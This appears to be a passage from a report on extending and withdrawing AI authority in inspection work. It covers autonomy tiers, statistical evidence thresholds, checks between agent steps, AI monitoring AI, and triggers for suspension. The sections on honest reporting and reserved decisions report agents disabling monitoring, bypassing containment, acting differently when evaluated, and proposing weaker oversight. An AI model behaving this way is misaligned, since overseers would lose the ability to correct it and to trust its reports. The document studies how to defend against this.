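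The AI holds none of these decisions. If the body later lets it pass clear X-rays without an examiner, the third row will need a new holder, and the obvious choice is the manager who approved that use. She would then answer for every weld the AI passes, so she would need to know its error rate on those welds and have the power to stop it.

The certification body can test the table on an accident that has already happened elsewhere. At the packaging site, for example, for months nobody seems to have had the job of comparing the ratings with one another. If no row in the table would cover a similar error at the certification body, the body needs to add one.

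## Extending or withdrawing the AI's authority

A manager who lets an AI pass clear X-rays without an examiner bases that decision on the evidence she has at the time. A year later she has thousands more results, perhaps a new version of the model, and colleagues who want the AI to do more. She has to decide whether to extend the AI's authority, and she needs a way to withdraw it.

### Three staged schemes

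HAIF, Bara's framework for teams of people and AI, has four tiers of autonomy. At the lowest tier, AI assists a person who does the work. At the second, AI produces the work and a person reviews all of it. At the third, people review only a sample, and Bara suggests starting at 20%. At the fourth, people handle exceptions and audit the work periodically.

A team chooses the tier by rating how well defined the task is, how easily someone can verify the result, how bad an error would be, and how well the AI has done this type of task before. Only evidence from lower tiers can raise the last rating, so an AI that is new to weld X-rays starts as "unproven" however well it reads mammograms. To move up, the AI has to spend at least three work cycles at the first tier, five at the second and eight at the third, without a critical error. With two-week cycles, getting through all three tiers takes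 at least 32 weeks. Moving down is immediate after a critical error, and any team member can order it without formal approval.

Taken literally, the scheme bars an unproven AI from any task where errors would be serious, so the AI could never earn a better rating on that task. An organisation can avoid this problem by having the AI read real X-rays while people decide without seeing its answers, then comparing its answers with their decisions.

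At the oil company ExxonMobil, an AI's capability rating sets only the upper limit on what it may do. Reviewers lower the permission from that limit until they find the risk acceptable, as Zheng and colleagues describe. If the risk is unacceptable even at the lowest level of permission, the developers have to redesign the system.

Two of the company's systems have authority one level below their ceilings. One finds gaps in drilling data and could repair them alone, but a person approves the consequential repairs because a bad one could corrupt data that other systems use. The other helps engineers work through about 20,000 field reports a year. It may only advise, because nobody can check its conclusions against an independent source of truth and engineers can't correct a badly sized piece of equipment once it is down a well. The company can later give either system more authority without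 changing the AI, for example after building better ways to reverse a repair.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies systems by how people and AI share the work. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists four levels. At Level 0, AI gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision. At Level 1 it assists a person, at Level 2 it can act automatically under human oversight, and at Level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

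Under EASA's concept paper of March 2024, the user of a Level 2 system can override it at any time and stays accountable. A Level 3 system has full authority to make and carry out decisions, with a person either monitoring remotely or not involved at all. The concept paper left Level 3 for later because giving a system this authority raises new questions about who is accountable. A proposed new edition, which EASA (2026) released in June for ten weeks of comment, explores Level 3. However, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the agency's first proposed AI regulations cover only systems that assist or cooperate with people, and in September the agency had yet to answer public comments on the proposal.

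EASA's levels describe a system's design, and an AI does not move to a higher level by performing well. The agency sets a separate limit based on how dangerous a failure would be. Under the 2024 paper, it will not at first accept machine-learning components in the most safety-critical functions, even if they only assist a pilot. It plans to revisit that limit as experience accumulates.

HAIF has the most explicit promotion rule of the three schemes, but the rule is based on the number of work cycles, and a cycle can contain five cases or 5,000.

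### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose an AI fails in a share *r* of cases. If the cases are independent, the chance that *n* of them contain no failure is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *r* at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *r* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

To show that an AI fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases, an organisation needs about 30,000 cases without a failure. If the true rate were any higher, at least one failure would turn up in that many cases more than 95% of the time. Eight HAIF cycles of 50 cases each provide 400 cases, which, even without a failure, are enough to show only that the rate is below about 1 in 133.

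One failure raises the number of cases required from 30,000 to about 47,000, and two raise it to about 63,000. Even an AI that is twice as good as required, with a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000, has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 cases without a failure.

To show that an AI misses fewer than 1% of faulty welds, an inspector also has to count only faulty welds, and she needs about 300 with no misses. If 6 welds in 1,000 are faulty, as in the earlier example of 100,000 items, she would have to check about 50,000 welds to find 300 faulty ones.

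A case counts as clean only if someone would have noticed a failure. If reviewers catch 62% of errors, as in the earlier example of seeded errors, 30,000 cases with no discovered failure show only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 6,200. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take about 48,000 such cases.

### When a clean record misleads

The 3/*n* bound applies only if the past cases are independent of one another and resemble the future ones.

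Rare conditions can be missing from the record. Suppose 1 weld in 50,000 uses an unusual alloy and the AI misjudges every one of them. A run of 30,000 welds has a 55% chance of containing none. The AI's overall failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, but anyone walking under a weld in that alloy is relying on a wrong judgement. Waiting for 300 such welds would take about 15 million inspections, so the organisation has to seek them out or make them.

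Cases are not independent when one cause can affect many of them. At the packaging site, the AI underrated deviations for a reason that applied to the whole site. If 30,000 clean cases come from 30 sites and such problems affect whole sites, the effective sample size may be close to 30. The upper bound on the share of sites with a problem is then about 10%.

Repeated cases can also inflate test scores. Ghanem cites a model for finding vulnerable code that scored 68% on a widely used test. Its score fell to about 3% after researchers removed duplicated and mislabelled examples.

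Old evidence becomes less relevant when conditions change, and only new tests can show by how much. The supplier may update the model, a factory may buy new cameras, or welders may switch to a different technique. The draft European rules for medicines manufacture, which regulators have reopened for discussion, allow only frozen models in critical work. This prevents model updates but not changes in equipment or technique.

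Past error rates are almost irrelevant when someone is trying to fool the AI. A contractor who discovers that the AI misses cracks near the edge of an image can frame his photographs so that the cracks appear there. The AI may have failed only once in 50,000 ordinary cases and still fail on every case he submits. Ghanem reports an experiment with GPT-4, now a very old model, in which adding unrelated library functions to a program reversed the model's judgement of the program's security in about one case in four. For an AI that faces opponents, testing by a team paid to fool it provides better evidence than another 10,000 routine cases.

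### How long an AI may work between checks

Some AI agents carry out a whole inspection as a chain of steps, such as requesting records, reading them, calculating a load and drafting the findings. An early mistake can make every later step wrong. Li and colleagues give a formula for how many steps an agent may take before a check.

If each step is right with probability at least *p*, given that the steps before it were right, then *L* steps in a row are all right with probability at least *p*ᴸ. Requiring this to reach a chosen target gives the longest permitted stretch:

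*L*\* = the whole-number part of ln(target) / ln(*p*)

With *p* = 0.95 and a target of 0.5, the ratio is 13.5, so the agent may take 13 steps. With *p* = 0.99 and a target of 0.9, it may take 10.

| Reliability per step | Steps allowed, target 50% | Steps allowed, target 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 13 | 2 |
| 99% | 68 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 692 | 105 |

The target matters as much as the reliability. A 50% target allows up to half of the stretches to reach the check with an error, which few inspection bodies would accept. At 99% reliability per step, raising the target from 50% to 90% cuts the permitted stretch from 68 steps to 10.

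The formula does not require the steps to be independent, but it does rest on other assumptions:

- Each stretch starts from a correct state.
- The reliability *p* is a minimum that holds in every situation the formula covers. An average over easy and hard situations is not enough.
- A "step" always means the same amount of work, including any correction the agent makes within it.
- A step that causes irreversible damage counts as wrong, even if the agent later gets back on course.

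The 3/*n* bound also applies to estimating *p*, the reliability of each step. Showing that a step is at least 99% reliable takes about 300 steps without an error, and hard situations require a separate 300. If *p* is 0.98 instead of 0.99, the permitted stretch at a 90% target falls from 10 steps to 5.

The checks also have to correct errors reliably. In Li and colleagues' example, an agent takes 100 steps, each 95% reliable, with eight checks spaced at most 13 steps apart, including one at the end. If each check corrects at least 99% of the errors that reach it, the chance that at least one check leaves an error uncorrected is at most 3.8%. If each corrects only 62%, that upper limit rises to 81%. An organisation with weak reviewers would gain more from improving their reviews than from fine-tuning how often they check.

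Li and colleagues would also place a check before any serious irreversible action, wherever it falls in the sequence. ExxonMobil goes further than the formula and limits its agents' chains of reasoning to three or four steps, because language models become less reliable over longer chains.

### Whether an AI reports honestly

An AI that inspects welds often also writes the report listing the welds it inspected. An organisation that relies on the report needs to know whether the AI actually inspected every weld listed.

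Incidents at AI companies give some reason for doubt. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring disabled, and that agents with strong hacking skills have bypassed restrictions meant to contain them. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring can be disabled in simple ways.

A few known incidents show that an organisation can't assume its records cover everything an agent did, though they don't give a failure rate. Whether the agent meant to hide anything makes little difference to the people under the walkway.

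Testing an AI for honesty before relying on it helps only partly, because the AI may recognise the test. According to Pistillo and colleagues, models increasingly notice when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. Standard evaluations recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had trained to be misaligned, meaning to pursue goals their developers did not intend. If an AI behaves well only when it recognises a test, 30,000 test cases without misbehaviour show very little about how it behaves in ordinary work.

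An organisation can rely less on the AI's honesty. A separate system that the AI can't alter should store the original X-rays and record which files the AI opened. An inspector can then re-examine the welds from a random sample of finished reports. Under Li and colleagues' proposition about records, if an honest report and a false one would leave the same record, only evidence from outside that record can tell them apart.

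### AI checking AI

People can't re-examine everything, so organisations increasingly use one AI to check another. This can work very well. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a 2025 competition run by the American defence research agency DARPA, AI systems found 54 of 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in software. They produced accepted repairs for 68% of these and also discovered 18 previously unknown flaws in real code. The rules banned human help. Ghanem gives the average cost as about $152 per task. Finding software flaws suits machines partly because a program can often confirm a flaw by triggering it.

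However, a checking AI can catch problems only in the material it reads. Pistillo and colleagues note that Anthropic's assessment of its monitoring covers only its most-used internal platform, and that OpenAI monitors its models in most deployment settings but not all. An inspection body should therefore record which reports its checking AI has read. Pistillo and colleagues also warn that a monitor may share blind spots with the agents it checks, which is harder to fix than a gap in coverage.

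Ghanem proposes measuring shared errors with a ratio:

the checker's miss rate on the first AI's own errors / its miss rate on errors from an independent source

A ratio of 1 means the checker catches the first AI's errors as often as it catches errors from other sources. In the earlier example of 1,000 requirements, the tester missed 43% of the builder's errors but only 6% of planted ones, a ratio of about 7.

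Buying the checker from another company helps less than expected, because different suppliers often train on much of the same public data. Ghanem cites evidence that models' errors are becoming more alike as the models become more capable, and that models acting as judges favour their own output. AI systems for building, defending and testing software may all fail together, but Ghanem acknowledges that this is still a hypothesis. Researchers have so far measured shared errors mainly between pairs of models.

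Shared AI models undermine the old safeguard of independent checking. IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for verification, treats a checker as independent if it is technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer. Two companies can meet that test while using the same AI model. If a manufacturer's AI approves a pump and the certification body's AI is a copy of it, the certificate adds much less assurance than it appears to. The rule in ISO/IEC 17065 that separates those who evaluate a product from those who decide whether to certify it does not prevent this either.

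A different kind of checker is more likely to make different mistakes. A program that calculates whether a beam can carry its load does not tend to err in the same ways as a language model, although it catches only the faults its formula covers. Independence also matters for an exemption that EASA suggests for aviation tools, under which a tool may not need formal qualification if its outputs are "fully and independently verified". A check by a second copy of the same model would be weak evidence of independent verification.

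### Decisions that a good record does not transfer

In Li and colleagues' formula, the permitted stretch between checks grows without limit as reliability approaches 100%. Better performance can therefore remove most of the routine checks, but it does not settle who has the authority to set or change the goal. Li and colleagues also keep a human sign-off wherever rules require an answerable person. That reason for human involvement is less permanent, because legislators can change the rules.

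HAIF also keeps an AI at the second tier if an error could have serious legal, financial or safety consequences, even when the AI has the best possible record and the task is clearly defined with results that are easy to verify. This is a cautious policy choice, and the retinal screening system that clears diabetic patients without a doctor would violate it.

The hardest test case is the development of AI itself. AI companies are delegating their research and development to AI agents, which Pistillo and colleagues call the "Handoff". Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People still make the major go/no-go decisions at the leading companies, but Pistillo and colleagues report that these companies expect AI to run the whole process in 2027 or 2028.

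They want companies to disclose which of these decisions they reserve for people, however capable AI becomes. Their examples include:

- starting a costly training run or scaling up an experiment
- deploying a model inside or outside the company
- weakening the oversight of AI agents
- choosing which version of a model to develop further
- continuing, delaying or pausing work on the basis of a risk assessment
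- shutting down agents or training runs, and retiring or replacing models

It is unclear which decisions the companies have committed to reserve for people. Anthropic has said it is considering human approval for certain decisions, but not which ones. Pistillo and colleagues also want companies to report how often people override deliberately flawed proposals, and any case in which an AI made a decision reserved for people. They recommend that outsiders examine these reports. Apollo Research, which published the recommendations, tests AI monitors, so it has an interest in outside review.

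The main reason to reserve these decisions for people is that a mistake could be severe or hard to reverse. An AI with hidden goals could approve a successor that shares them, or a safety experiment that wastes resources. Pistillo and colleagues add that such goals may be harder to detect in a broad research decision than in a narrow task. Better ways of detecting misalignment would weaken both arguments.

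A decision to weaken oversight is different because it damages the evidence needed to judge it. Suppose an AI has made 30,000 good decisions and then proposes that people stop reading half of its logs. If the proposal is a mistake, the logs they still read may not reveal it, and the AI's record will look as clean as before. AI agents at these companies already help produce the tests for new models and summarise the results, so part of the evidence for extending their authority comes from AI. The same problem arises on a smaller scale when an inspection AI recommends fewer re-inspections.

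Reserving shutdowns for people is the most doubtful item on the list. In one case OpenAI disclosed, its monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that. An automatic monitor able to pause the agent could have acted sooner. Pistillo and colleagues accept that slow review may push companies towards automatic stops, and ask companies to report those stops separately. A sensible compromise would let a machine pause an agent but require a person to restart it, at least where a pause would not cause serious harm.

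### The cost of waiting and the cost of taking work back

Human approval takes up a larger share of a project's time as the rest of the work speeds up. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, of which people spend 10 on approvals. If AI cuts the other 90 hours to one, the project takes 11 hours, and approvals still take 10 of them. Halving the approval time would have shortened the original project by 5%, but it shortens the faster one by 45%. Anthropic has reported that around 80% of the time in sessions with Claude is spent waiting for human input.

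A company that keeps its approvals may therefore fall behind a competitor that drops them. Outside the AI industry, delay can also injure people. If an AI would find cancers that radiologists miss, a clinic will miss more cancers each month it waits to adopt it. An organisation should estimate the harm from HAIF's slow promotions before deciding how long to wait.

However, authority can be very hard to take back from the AI. In the earlier example, the AI released 60,000 of 100,000 items and saved 2,000 hours of reading. If the organisation then cuts its staff and later withdraws the AI's permission to release items, it will have 2,000 hours of reading and nobody to do it. Its remaining inspectors may also be out of practice on routine items, and newer ones may never have read any.

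A sudden surge of flags can also overwhelm human reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags. At Anthropic's rate of about 50 human reviews a week, clearing them would take about 100 weeks, although the company could presumably work faster in an emergency. AI companies have started to test what their monitors miss, but none has published a comparable test of the people who are supposed to catch those misses.

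Before an organisation extends an AI's authority, it should decide what it will do if it has to withdraw that authority. It could keep enough trained staff to take over, arrange to borrow some from another body, or accept that work will stop. A lift inspector can usually leave a lift closed, but a cancer clinic can't stop reading scans. The clinic should test its plan by switching the AI off for a day or two each year.

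### When to withdraw permission

Bara would lower an AI's tier after one critical error, after two consecutive cycles with too many errors, or when a team no longer has enough people to validate the work. EASA asks how authorities will detect changes in the data, cyber threats, misuse and unexpected behaviour once a system is in use. Adding the problems above gives a working list for an inspection body:

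| Trigger | Immediate response |
|---|---|
| A miss that caused serious harm or could have | Stop unread releases and re-examine similar past cases |
| Too many errors in two consecutive periods | Return to human review of every case |
| A new model version, camera, site or type of case | Run the AI in the background until new tests are complete |
| Reviewers catch fewer seeded errors, or flagged cases wait too long | Reduce the volume the AI handles, or add reviewers |
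| The AI exceeds its permission, alters a log or misreports its work | Suspend it and preserve the evidence |
| Someone finds a reliable way to fool it | Stop releases that the trick could affect |
| The checking AI shares more of the first AI's errors than expected | Replace the checker, and have people check in the meantime |

Before setting a limit on the AI's error rate, an organization should calculate how often chance alone would break it and how reliably it would catch a real decline. Suppose the limit is 1% and each period has 200 cases with known answers, so three or more errors break it. An AI with a true error rate of 0.5% will break the limit by chance in about 8% of periods, but in two given consecutive periods only about 0.6% of the time, which is a good reason to wait for a second bad period before acting. But if the true rate rises to 2%, the AI has only a 58% chance of breaking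 the limit in both of the next two periods. A two-period rule is therefore too slow to be the only protection where errors are dangerous, though larger samples would help.

Any examiner should be able to suspend the AI, but only a named manager with new evidence should be able to restore it. If the developer repairs the AI by changing the model, the count of clean cases starts again from zero because the repaired system is a different one. The manager may give earlier results some weight if she can show that the repair left the relevant behaviour unchanged.
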